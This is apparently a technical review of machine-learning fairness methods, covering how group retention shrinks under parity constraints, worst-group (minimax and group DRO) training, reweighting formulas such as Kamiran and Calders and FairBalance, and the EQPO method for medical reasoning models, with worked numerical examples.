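Robust training aims to improve worst-case performance, not parity. According to the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), better worst-case performance only sometimes narrows gaps in equalised odds.

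*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when a developer enforces parity in every round of the same retention model. The developer sets a separate score cut-off for each group, choosing the pair with the lowest average loss among those that satisfy the criterion. Without a criterion, each group would get its own best cut-off, however small it was.

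They study three criteria: demographic parity, equal false positive rates (which they call equal opportunity) and a single shared cut-off. Each ties the two groups' cut-offs together, so that raising one means raising the other. The developer must then compromise between the groups, and the larger group counts for more. As B shrinks, both cut-offs move towards what suits A, so B's errors rise and more of its members leave.

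Zhang and colleagues prove that under any of these criteria, a group's share keeps falling once it has started to fall. They assume that:

- the groups start in proportion to their newcomers, and both grow at first;
- each group's scores keep the same distribution, with positives and negatives fairly well separated;
- people leave because of errors, or because too few of the positive decisions in their group go to qualified people.

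If scores also respond to past decisions, but only slowly, the decline can be faster. In the long run

users in A / users in B = (newcomers in A / newcomers in B) × (1 − retention in B) / (1 − retention in A)

With 90 and 10 newcomers, this ratio is 9 × 0.20 / 0.05 = 36. Zhang and colleagues warn that a group may vanish from the data. With a constant flow of newcomers, however, its share approaches zero only if the other group's retention approaches 100%.

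Demographic parity can itself start the loop. In the earlier example with base rates of 60% and 20%, imposing it cut group B's accuracy from 100% to 60% and left group A's unchanged. If errors make people leave, the constraint causes group B to shrink.

Equalised odds is stricter than any of the criteria in the proof, and should do less harm. If base rates match, it keeps accuracy equal across groups, and therefore retention too. If base rates differ, accuracy can still differ, as in the earlier example with 75% in A and 63% in B. If retention equals accuracy, B falls from 10% of newcomers to 7% of users, a much smaller drop than the earlier one to 2.7%.

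Zhang and colleagues propose equalising whatever makes people leave. If people leave because of errors, the right criterion is equal loss, or accuracy parity, which keeps each group's share of users equal to its share of newcomers. If they leave because they are rejected, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may happen with loans or jobs, the same reasoning favours demographic parity. More generally, the researchers propose modelling how people respond, calculating each group's long-run size under each possible pair of cut-offs, and choosing a pair that best preserves the ratio between the groups among newcomers.

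The developer can preserve the ratio by levelling down. If it lowers A's retention from 95% to 80% to match B's, A shrinks from 1,800 users to 450. B again makes up 10% of the data, but it still has 50 users, and they get no better service.

In simulations with artificial data, accuracy parity preserved the groups' shares. The other three criteria left one group dominant, even in some cases where the other group had more newcomers. Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on the Adult dataset, but they had to simulate the departures because the dataset contains none.

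### Evidence from real products

*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest field dataset here, about 410 million interactions between users and items on a commercial music service. It counts users as lost after 30 days without an interaction. Close to half of the users who mostly chose niche items left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular ones.

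These groups are defined by taste, and the comparison doesn't show that poor recommendations caused the difference. People with niche tastes may be more willing to change services anyway. The researchers did find that users who left tended to click on items further down the list, which suggests that the ranking suited them less well.

They also built a model in which the rate at which people return can fall to zero, so a group can disappear. A group disappears when the other group's share of users exceeds a threshold, which depends on how easily the model can tell the two tastes apart. The threshold can move over time. In one simulation with equal groups, both became more active before the threshold dropped from 0.53 to 0.49 and the niche group disappeared. When the researchers fitted the model to the music data, it predicted that niche users would leave.

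Shashidhar and colleagues recommend accuracy parity between the two groups, the criterion that Zhang and colleagues also favour when errors cause users to leave. The two papers seem to conflict because Shashidhar and colleagues call their criterion equalised odds. In their model, the label to predict is the user's group, so the true positive rate is accuracy for one group and the true negative rate is accuracy for the other. Equalising these rates therefore equalises accuracy.

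There is evidence of unequal service to demographic groups, but not of the whole loop. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2021) found that recommendations were less useful for women than for men, and steadily less useful for older users. It also found that usage differed between groups, but it didn't measure who left. The loop may operate even if nobody leaves, because users who get less relevant recommendations engage less, as *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) notes.

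Companies could measure retention by group, but a short trial may mislead them. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, simulated a change that improved recommendations by 75% for one segment of users and worsened them by 6% for another. The total number of users rose for two periods, stayed above its old level until the seventh, and then settled below it. The total rose at first because the segment with better recommendations responded quickly, while the larger segment with worse ones shrank slowly.

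Whether a group shrinks also depends on how new users arrive. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a simulated platform that began with 496 users from one group and 504 from the other. Whenever someone left, the probability that the replacement came from a given group equalled that group's current share of users, to imitate people joining where others like them already are. The group that began with 504 ended up with 8.9% of the users. The simulation has no equivalent of the fixed arrivals that keep B from disappearing in Hashimoto and colleagues' model.

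Competition can make departures less harmful. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies several services that each retrain on their own users, while groups move towards whichever service predicts them best. In the stable outcomes, each group uses one service, and total loss is lower than if a single service served everyone. People whom one speech recogniser serves badly may therefore end up with another that suits them, but this is little help to a patient whose hospital uses only one diagnostic model.

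A related feedback loop can occur even when nobody leaves. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) repeatedly trained language models on their own output. Demographic disparities widened even as the models improved on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

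## Training for the worst-performing group

The most direct way to target per-group performance is to replace the average loss with the worst-group loss. Training then looks for the model that minimises

the largest of L(A), L(B) and the losses of any other groups

Researchers call this the minimax objective because it minimises the maximum loss across groups. In the earlier example of 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, the trained model had a loss of 0.10 in A and 0.40 in B, while another setting of the same model would have had a loss of 0.12 in A and 0.25 in B. The table adds a third model with equal losses.

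| Model | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average loss | Gap | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.130 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.133 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.25 |

Minimising average loss selects model 1, and requiring equal losses selects model 3. The minimax objective rules out model 1 but ranks models 2 and 3 equally, because only the highest loss counts. If the developer breaks the tie by average loss, they would use model 2. Its gap of 0.13 remains because closing it would raise A's loss without lowering B's.

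Papers on this objective often trace it to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers*, apply this to error rates. They accept a gap if every way of narrowing it would either raise someone's error rate or fail to help the worst-off group. The analogy is loose, because the group with the highest error rate need not be the least advantaged in society. Some authors use "Rawlsian" for nearly the opposite idea. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* defines it as minimising the variance of the groups' average utilities, which would favour model 3 over model 2.

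*M2FGB* (Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2025) restates a theorem, called "no unnecessary harm", that no group has a higher loss under a minimax model than under any available model that gives every group the same loss. If a group did, its loss would exceed the one all groups share under the equal-loss model. The equal-loss model would then have a lower worst-group loss, so the first model would not be minimax.

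### A game between a learner and a regulator

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, find such a model by setting up a game. A "learner" chooses models and a "regulator" chooses how much each group counts:

1. Give each group a weight equal to its share of the data.
2. Train a model that minimises the weighted sum of the groups' losses.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(step size × the group's loss).
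4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, keeping every model.
5. For each prediction, use one of these models, chosen at random.

Suppose the weights are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the losses are 0.2 and 0.8, and the step size is 1. A's weight becomes 0.9 × e^0.2 = 1.10 and B's becomes 0.1 × e^0.8 = 0.22. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.83 and 0.17. If the losses never changed, B's weight would reach 0.55 after four updates. Normally the losses do change, because as B's weight grows, the learner finds models that suit B better and A worse. The weights stop moving when the two losses are equal. If B's loss stays higher whatever the learner does, nearly all the weight ends up on B.

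For losses between 0 and 1, Diana and colleagues prove that the result is within ε of the lowest possible worst-group loss after

ln(number of groups) / (2ε²) rounds

With two groups and ε = 0.01, that is about 3,500 rounds, each of which trains a complete model. The proof also assumes that the learner finds the best model in every round. This is possible for linear regression but not for classification errors, where developers have to train on a smoother loss and hope that this also reduces the errors.

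The groups may overlap, so a developer can protect women and Black people at once. The model also doesn't need a person's group as an input when it makes a prediction, which matters where the law forbids using that information.

A second version of the algorithm lets the developer set a ceiling. It looks for the model with the lowest overall loss among those that keep every group's loss at or below the ceiling. Each group has an extra weight that starts at zero and changes every round by

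step size × (the group's loss − the ceiling)

but never goes below zero. FairGrad's weights, by contrast, followed the gap between groups and could turn negative, which rewarded errors in the better-served group. Here the weights follow the level of loss, so a group's extra weight grows only while the group is above the ceiling.

The ceiling on overall error is essential if the aim is a low false positive rate, because a model can get that rate to zero in every group by predicting negative for everybody. On the Compas dataset, the model with the fewest errors had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Diana and colleagues could lower this to 5% with an overall error rate of 39%, or to zero with an overall error rate of 44%.

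### Compared with equal error rates

Diana and colleagues also compared minimax training with an algorithm that equalises error rates. Both methods used the same kind of classifier on the Compas dataset, with groups defined by race and by sex. Under minimax training, group error rates ranged from 29.5% to about 32.5%. Equal-error training gave every group a higher error rate, between 38% and 39%.

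These figures come from the training data and concern equal overall error rates, not equalised odds. Equalised odds allows groups to have different overall error rates when their base rates differ, as they do on Compas.

I think the result also overstates how much error equality requires. Diana and colleagues themselves say that error rates are easy to equalise by starting from the minimax model and adding errors to every group below the maximum. On Compas, flipping some predictions at random would give every group an error rate of about 32.5%. The other six points come from the equal-error algorithm and the kinds of model it could choose, not from equality itself.

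A cleaner comparison used hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups. The only effect of moving from minimax to equal errors was levelling down, because the errors for autumn and winter rose to the minimax level while those for spring and summer stayed the same.

The "no unnecessary harm" theorem doesn't extend to equalised odds. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of the truly positive people in both groups and wrongly selects 30% of the truly negative people in both. A developer who applied the minimax objective to each combination of group and label might bring all four error rates to 20%. The worst rate would fall from 30% to 20%, but the model would miss twice as many truly positive people.

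### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Retraining from scratch thousands of times is impractical for a large neural network. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead update the weights during a single training run. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), trains against the worst possible mix of the groups. The worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so this is the minimax objective again. Each step works as follows:

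1. Pick a group at random and draw a sample from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(step size × the sample's loss).
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the sample's loss, in proportion to the group's weight.

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. They found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm is guaranteed to converge only when the loss is convex, so the guarantee doesn't cover neural networks.

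With a convex loss, some fixed set of weights leads to the minimax model, but without convexity there may be no such set. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which the minimax model has a worst loss of 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst loss of 1.

The experiments define groups by combining the label with an attribute that tends to go with it. On CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the four groups combine hair colour with sex. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. On MultiNLI, a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions in this dataset often contain words such as "never", so a model can score well on average by relying on those words. The six groups combine the three answers with the presence or absence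 of such words. The table shows accuracy on test data.

| Dataset and training | Average loss: overall, worst group | Group DRO: overall, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, full training | 94.8%, 41.1% | 94.7%, 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty on parameters | 95.8%, 37.8% | 93.5%, 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6%, 25.0% | 91.8%, 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, full training | 82.5%, 65.7% | 82.0%, 66.4% |
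| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8%, 66.0% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

After full training, group DRO did no better than average-loss training for the worst group on CelebA and barely better on MultiNLI. Both methods had fitted at least 99% of the training samples in every group, so the worst-group objective no longer had any effect. Equalised odds penalties lose their effect in large networks for the same reason.

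Regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, makes the choice of objective matter again. Sagawa and colleagues either stopped training early or added a strong penalty on large parameter values. The network could no longer fit every training example, so which groups it fitted depended on the objective. With early stopping on CelebA, the model trained on average loss correctly classified only 14% of the worst group's training photographs, compared with 85% for group DRO. Regularisation without group DRO lowered the worst group's test accuracy from 41.1% to 25.0%.

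The parameter penalty didn't help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked. On a third dataset, of birds photographed against land or water, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% even after full training.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test data. On the bird photographs, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest, even with the strong penalty. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a handicap to each group's loss before deciding which is worst:

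adjusted loss = L(g) + C / √(number of training samples in g)

For a given C, a group of 100 examples gets a handicap ten times as large as a group of 10,000. The handicap raised worst-group accuracy on the bird dataset from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered overall accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by about one percentage point.

*Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (Mao, Deng et al., 2023) describes another way to avoid the memorisation problem. The method trains the whole network on average loss, then retrains only the last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. This layer has too few parameters to memorise the data. On CelebA, training the whole network on the worst-group loss gave a worst-group accuracy of 100% on training photographs but 39% on test photographs. Retraining only the last layer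 gave 87% on training photographs and 80% on test photographs.

Part of that gain came from the balanced data. When the last layer was trained on the same data with an ordinary loss, it reached 73% on test photographs, so the minimax objective added about seven points. On a second set of faces, where the task was to distinguish younger from older people, last-layer training raised worst-group accuracy only from 71% to 75%, and average accuracy fell by nearly three points.

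### M2FGB and language models

Many decisions about people rely on tables of records, where developers often use gradient boosting. This method builds a model out of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. M2FGB, from Pereira and colleagues, adapts it to minimise

(1 − λ) × average loss + λ × worst-group loss

After each tree, M2FGB shifts weight towards the groups with the highest loss, and the next tree corrects the weighted errors, so it needs only one training run. Training took 1.7 to 4.1 times as long as ordinary gradient boosting, compared with 12 to 42 times for Diana and colleagues' algorithm.

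The average-loss term also breaks ties between models with the same worst-group loss, so model 2 in the first table beats model 3 for any λ below 1. Model 2 beats model 1 once λ exceeds about 0.02, because its worst-group loss is 0.15 lower and its average loss is only 0.003 higher.

Pereira and colleagues tested M2FGB on Brazilian students' exam results, with eight groups defined by race and gender. On the training data, it raised the lowest true positive rate of any group to nearly 75%, while ordinary gradient boosting never got it above 50%. On test data from four datasets, its combinations of accuracy and worst-group true positive rate were competitive with or better than those of the other methods. But selecting models mainly for a high worst-group true positive rate produced models that predicted positive for everybody on three of the four datasets. When the task was to predict exam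 scores, putting more emphasis on the worst group increased that group's test error, probably because the model had fitted a few students too closely.

The MultiNLI results come from BERT, an early language model that is tiny by today's standards. More recent methods apply similar ideas to reinforcement learning, including *Multi-Task GRPO* for tasks and Dai and colleagues' EQPO for groups of patients. In GRPO, unlike in group DRO, a prompt provides no training signal when every answer fails, however much weight its group has. Extra weight can therefore help a failing group only through prompts that the model sometimes gets right.

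### When the worst group cannot improve

The worst group may have a high loss because its labels are noisy or because the available features predict little. Suppose B's loss stays at 0.40 whatever the learner does, while A's is 0.10. With starting weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B and a step size of 1, B's weight would reach 98% after 20 rounds. A change that raised A's loss by 0.04 and lowered B's by 0.001 would then reduce the weighted loss. Once B's loss can fall no further, keeping A's loss below 0.40 also doesn't improve the worst-group objective.

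Methods that don't use group labels are more likely to leave the worst-performing group worse off, because they can put the weight on any set of badly predicted people. In *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied Hashimoto and colleagues' robust training to data on law students, using squared error as the loss. Average-loss training gave an overall loss of 0.129 and a worst-group loss of 0.198, while robust training gave about 0.25 for both. A model would get the same loss by predicting 0.5 for everybody, which is the safest prediction if any small set of people could receive all the weight. Robust training almost eliminated the gap between groups, but the worst group was worse off than under average-loss training. The same thing happened on the Compas dataset.

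Wang and colleagues' own method reduces the variance of individual losses and is designed not to raise the average. On the law student data, it lowered the worst-group loss to 0.191 with almost no change in the overall loss. The benefits were much smaller for classification accuracy, because a prediction can move closer to the right answer without crossing the cut-off.

When groups are known, a ceiling or an average-loss term limits the damage from a group whose performance cannot be improved. Another approach is to judge performance on each group against what is possible for that group. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) contrasts two such methods with group DRO. Minimax regret measures the gap between a group's loss and the lowest loss any model could achieve for that group. Relative improvement measures how much of the possible improvement over a baseline the model has achieved.

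Suppose the baseline loss is 0.50 in both groups, and the lowest achievable loss is 0.05 in A and 0.35 in B.

| Model | Loss in A | Loss in B | Worst-group loss | Largest regret | Smallest relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 67% |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 44% |

Group DRO selects model Y, which triples A's loss to lower B's by a tenth. Model X scores better on the other two measures, but they require an estimate of each group's lowest achievable loss, which is hardest to get for a small group. They also don't account for losses that better data could reduce. If B's loss is high because nobody collected the features that would predict B's outcomes, a regret of 0.05 makes the model look satisfactory even though the remedy is to collect those features.

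### The price in overall accuracy

When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Because overall accuracy covers every example, a small drop can mean many more errors. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 88.9% and overall accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.9%. According to Mao and colleagues, the test set has 19,962 photographs, of which 180 show blond men. Group DRO therefore classified at least 74 more blond men correctly and made about 470 more mistakes on everybody else.

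Adding six errors for each one removed is a bad trade-off if all errors matter equally. It may be a good one if the affected group would otherwise be unable to use the product at all, or if errors harm that group more. Developers can vary the ceiling in Diana and colleagues' second algorithm, or λ in M2FGB, to compare a range of such trade-offs, but they still have to decide which one to accept.

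### The need for group labels

Group DRO and Diana and colleagues' algorithm both require each person's group label during training, but the law often makes these labels hard to obtain. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* notes that the European Union's data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, religion and political opinions. American lenders generally may not ask about race or sex, although Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Iyer (2021), in *Fair Machine Learning Under Limited Demographically Labeled Data*, point out an exception for testing compliance with fair-lending rules.

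This objection also applies to training with a parity penalty, which needs the same labels as the minimax objective. Developers don't always need labels for everyone, though. Ozdayi and colleagues train a model on a small labelled sample to predict the sensitive attribute, then use its predictions for everyone else. On the Adult income data, parity methods that used such predictions reduced gaps even when only about 20 people had labels. Group DRO could use predicted labels too, and Sagawa and colleagues' supplementary experiments suggest that it can tolerate imperfectly specified groups. But if the model predicts membership poorly for an unusual part of a group, those people would be left out of the weighting meant to protect them.

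### Why worst-group gains and parity can diverge

The worst-served group's results can improve a lot while a parity measure gets worse. Suppose group B has 100 people, 20 of them truly positive, and the model has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% on group A.

| | B's true positive rate | B's false positive rate | Errors in B | Largest gap with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 40% | 36 | 30 points |
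| After | 50% | 10% | 18 | 40 points |

B's errors fall by half, but the gap in equalised odds grows from 30 points to 40. The model has become better at rejecting the many people in B who are truly negative, but worse at finding the few who are truly positive. Zietlow and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they grouped people by sex.

The conflict with equalised odds mostly disappears if the groups are defined by both the sensitive attribute and the true label. If the highest error rate among these groups is r, every true positive rate is between 1 − r and 1, and every false positive rate is between 0 and r. Neither rate can therefore differ by more than r between, for example, men and women. Lowering r lowers the largest possible gap, although the actual gap can still rise or fall within that limit.

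Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA groups have this form. Their tuned group DRO model correctly classified at least 88.9% of every group, so its gap in equalised odds was at most about 11 points. The reported accuracies and group sizes imply a gap of at least 15 points for the model trained on average loss. Training for the worst group narrowed the gap in equalised odds here, even though that was not the training objective.

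Shah and colleagues also combine the attribute with the label and find that the two aims can agree. They leave an existing model's scores or internal features unchanged and choose a new decision rule that lowers the worst error rate. On Adult and Compas, their classifiers had smaller gaps between groups in false positive and false negative rates than a competing method designed to equalise false negative rates.

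Ozdayi and colleagues report the opposite. They compared parity methods with adversarially reweighted learning, described earlier, which looks for regions of predictable error. On Adult, adversarially reweighted learning left clearly larger gaps in selection rates and equalised odds than the parity methods did, even when those methods had labels for only 0.1% of the training data. Results on a dataset of bank customers were mixed. This is weak evidence about group DRO, because adversarially reweighted learning uses no group labels and isn't designed to equalise any rate.

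The parity measure that improves depends on what the training equalises. *A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities* (2025) observes that minimax training tends to give groups similar accuracy, so accuracy parity should often improve. Demographic parity need not improve, because even a perfect model can fail it. In the CelebA test photographs, about 20% of the women and 2% of the men have blond hair, so a model that predicts blond hair with a worst-group loss of zero would miss demographic parity by about 18 percentage points.

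Enforcing parity can also lower worst-group performance, but the size of the loss depends on the metric. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined a method that adjusts cut-offs to satisfy equalised odds. The method lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the worst-served subgroup defined by a combination of attributes. Balanced accuracy, which weights true positive and true negative rates equally, fell by only 3.2 points. Much of the 13.3-point drop reflects a different balance between false positives and false negatives, because the method chose its cut-offs to maximise balanced accuracy while the models in the comparison used their default cut-offs.

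*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) describes minimax training's effect on any particular fairness metric as unpredictable, and proposes a method, BADR, to control it. BADR considers only Pareto-efficient models, for which no group's loss could fall without another's rising. An inner step trains a model on a weighted average of the groups' losses, and an outer step adjusts the weights to improve whichever fairness metric the developer has chosen. In the paper's experiments, BADR improved the chosen metric more than minimax training did, without reducing overall accuracy on test data.

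Restricting the search to efficient models prevents levelling down, at least in the losses that BADR trains on, but it also limits how far a gap can close. In the first table, BADR could select model 1 or model 2 but never model 3, even if the developer asked for equal losses. Unlike minimax training, BADR does not specifically protect the worst-served group. If model 1 scored best on the developer's metric, BADR would select it and leave B with a loss of 0.40.

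## Giving small or difficult groups more weight

Minimax training finds each group's weight by repeatedly checking which group has the highest loss. Developers can instead set the weights with a formula based on a group's size, its mix of positive and negative labels, or how badly the model does on it. Some of these formulas are designed to improve predictions for a small group, while others are designed to achieve parity and can make that group's predictions worse.

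### Weighting by group size

The simplest formula gives each person a weight of 1 divided by the number of people in their group. Every group then has the same total weight, so training minimises the plain average of L(A) and L(B).

In the earlier example with a single cut-off, B was 5% of the people, and training on average loss would have switched to B's cut-off only if B had been more than 20%. Inverse-size weights raise B's share of the total weight to 50%, so training switches to B's cut-off. B's accuracy rises by 40 points and A's falls by 10.

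A milder formula divides each example's weight by the square root of its group's size. B's share of the total weight is then 18.7%, just under the 20% needed to move the cut-off, so B gains nothing.

The stronger weights make training noisier. With 950 people in A and 50 in B, half of the training objective depends on the 50 people in B. If losses vary equally within both groups, the weighted average is as uncertain as an ordinary average over 190 people, compared with about 720 for the square-root weights. One wrong label in B also counts as much as 19 wrong labels in A.

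Weights can also correct a fault in how the data were collected, if the developer knows how many examples are missing. In the illustration from Blum and Stangl, only one in three of B's positive examples reached the training data, so giving each of those examples a weight of 3 restores the original balance.

### Weighting by group and label

A widely used formula, from Kamiran and Calders, depends on the label as well as the group:

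weight = share(group) × share(label) / share(group and label together)

It gives every group the same weighted base rate. Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, propose a different formula:

weight = people in the group / people in the group with that label

This weighting makes positives and negatives count equally within each group. A variant with 1 as the numerator also gives every group the same total weight.

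The table shows the share of the total weight that each formula gives to each kind of person in the earlier example. That example has 1,000 people, with 800 in A (60% truly positive) and 200 in B (20% truly positive).

| Weights | A, positive | A, negative | B, positive | B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 32% | 4% | 16% |
| Inverse group size | 30% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Kamiran and Calders | 41.6% | 38.4% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
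| FairBalance | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| FairBalance variant | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Kamiran and Calders' weights and FairBalance keep B's share of the total weight at a fifth. They move weight from B's negatives to its positives, so false positives in B count less in training and false negatives count more.

If the model knows each person's group and estimates probabilities accurately, FairBalance amounts to selecting everyone whose chance of being positive is above their group's base rate. The cut-off is therefore 60% in A and 20% in B. The model selects a member of B whose chance of being positive is 30%, although such predictions will be wrong 70% of the time.

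Yu and colleagues chose this formula to aim for equalised odds. When logistic regression has a separate baseline for each group, the weighted average prediction in each group equals that group's weighted base rate. Suppose the average predicted probability is 80% for positives and 20% for negatives in both groups. Predictions are then 20 points too low for positives and 20 points too high for negatives. These errors must cancel for the weighted average to match the base rate, so positives and negatives must have equal total weight in each group. More generally, if the two averages are the same in every group, the weighted ratio of positives to negatives must be the same too. Equal ratios are therefore necessary for this version of equalised odds, which compares predicted probabilities.

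They are not sufficient. With equal weights for positives and negatives, the two averages add up to 100% in every group, but they can still differ between groups. The earlier classifier has true and false positive rates of 90% and 10% in group A, and 60% and 40% in group B. It meets the corresponding condition for decisions because both pairs add up to 100%.

Yu and colleagues tested the formulas with logistic regression on eight datasets, splitting each at random 30 times. The table gives median results on test data for two of the datasets, with four groups defined by sex and race (white or non-white). The "average odds gap" is half the largest difference between groups in the sum of the two rates.

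| Weights | Adult: accuracy | Adult: TPR gap | Adult: average odds gap | Compas: accuracy | Compas: TPR gap | Compas: average odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 19 points | 14 points | 67% | 23 points | 31 points |
| Kamiran and Calders | 84% | 17 | 8 | 67% | 11 | 7 |
| FairBalance | 81% | 8 | 3 | 66% | 7 | 5 |
| FairBalance variant | 81% | 8 | 5 | 66% | 10 | 7 |

FairBalance narrowed the gaps most. On Adult, accuracy fell by four points but AUC fell only from 0.91 to 0.90, so the model still ranked people almost as well and the main change was that it selected more of them. The variant, which gives the groups equal total weight, didn't narrow the gaps any further. The comparison measures only gaps and overall performance, so it doesn't show whether predictions improved for the smallest groups.

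The guarantee also covers only the predicted probabilities, not the decisions based on them. On a dataset of credit card defaults, FairBalance cut the average odds gap in predicted probabilities to zero on the training data, but the gap was 12 points after the model applied its cut-off.

### When reweighting hurts a small group

*Reweighting is not Harmless* tests Kamiran and Calders' weights on simulated people whose labels are all correct. Each dataset has 10,000 people, 7,000 of whom are used for training. Group B has a base rate of 10%. Group A makes up a fifth or half of the people, and its base rate is 7%, 10% or 13.5%. Three other features, unrelated to group, also affect the outcome. The simulation ran each of the six combinations of group size and base rate 3,000 times.

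When base rates were equal, the weights made almost no difference. The next table shows the results for logistic regression when base rates differed. The last column gives the change as cases per 10,000 group members.

| Group | Base rate, and the other group's | Change in share of positives missed | Extra missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, higher base rate | 13.5%, 10% | +6.1 points | 82 |
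| Half the people, higher base rate | 13.5%, 10% | +3.6 | 48 |
| Half the people, higher base rate | 10%, 7% | +5.3 | 53 |
| Majority, higher base rate | 10%, 7% | +2.0 | 20 |
| Minority, lower base rate | 7%, 10% | −11.2 | about −78 |

The weights helped a minority with a lower base rate and hurt one with a higher base rate. In the first row, the gap between the groups' miss rates narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of that narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so checking it would not have revealed the extra misses.

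The reason is that the weights move each group's predictions towards the overall base rate. For logistic regression that includes the group as an input, the shift in log-odds is

log-odds of the overall base rate − log-odds of the group's base rate

The overall base rate is always closer to the majority's, so the minority's predictions move further. In the first row the shift is −0.26, equivalent to raising the minority's cut-off from 50% to about 57%. For a majority with the higher base rate, the shift is −0.07 and the cut-off rises only to about 52%. Demographic parity moves the smaller group's cut-off further for much the same reason.

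The harm to a higher-risk minority appeared with all six kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to a small neural network, and ranged from 3.9 to 6.2 points. A decision tree had almost no gap before weighting (0.3 points), and the weights created one of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* recommends these weights only when groups should receive positive predictions at equal rates and there is evidence that bias has favoured one group over another. It advises developers to check group sizes and base rates first, and to compare each group's error rates before and after reweighting. If the aim is equal miss rates, separate cut-offs for each group may work better.

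Its example of postpartum depression shows how much the effect of the weights depends on the accuracy of the labels. If a minority really has more cases and the records are accurate, the weights will make the model miss more of those cases. If doctors screen the minority less often, its recorded base rate will be too low, and the same weights may partly correct the error.

The simulation didn't test weighting by group size or difficulty, so its results don't apply to those methods. It also gave every model group membership as an input, which many hospitals would avoid when groups are defined by race.

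### EQPO, a method for medical reasoning models

EQPO, short for Equitable Group Relative Policy Optimization, combines group size with difficulty. Dai and colleagues first presented it at a workshop in 2025 under the name FairGRPO, and revised it in 2026. It trains models that look at a medical image, reason in words and give a diagnosis. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model gives several answers about each patient. A correct diagnosis earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
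2. EQPO scores the answers as GRPO does, by comparing each with the others about the same patient.
3. It divides each score by √(number of cases) × (mean reward), calculated for the patient's group within that dataset.
4. It divides again by the same quantity for the dataset as a whole, which gives small and difficult datasets more weight.
5. It rescales all the scores in the batch to a standard spread, then updates the model.

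If group A has 100 times as many cases as group B and their mean rewards are equal, B supplies 1/101 of the learning signal under GRPO, or 1.0%. Under EQPO, each group's total is proportional to the square root of its size, so B's share is 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%. If B's mean reward were also half of A's, B's scores would double and its share would be 17%. This extra weight shrinks as the model improves on B.

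This arithmetic assumes that both groups' scores are similar in size before weighting. It also leaves out prompts that give GRPO no training signal, and EQPO can't help with those.

The weights may also be noisy. Each batch in the original version had 512 cases. If batches mirrored the training data, about 400 would be chest X-rays and about four would be brain scans, so a group's mean reward could depend on one or two patients.

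Dai and colleagues also tried dividing by group size itself. That would equalise the groups' totals, but the weights then ranged over several orders of magnitude and made training unstable.

### What EQPO achieved

The experiments used seven public datasets with about 280,000 records: chest X-rays, mammograms, brain scans, lung ultrasound videos and three collections of skin images. The groups were men, women and four age bands. Dai and colleagues compared EQPO with GRPO, with two similar reinforcement learning methods (RLOO and REINFORCE++), and with GRPO combined with either resampling or group DRO.

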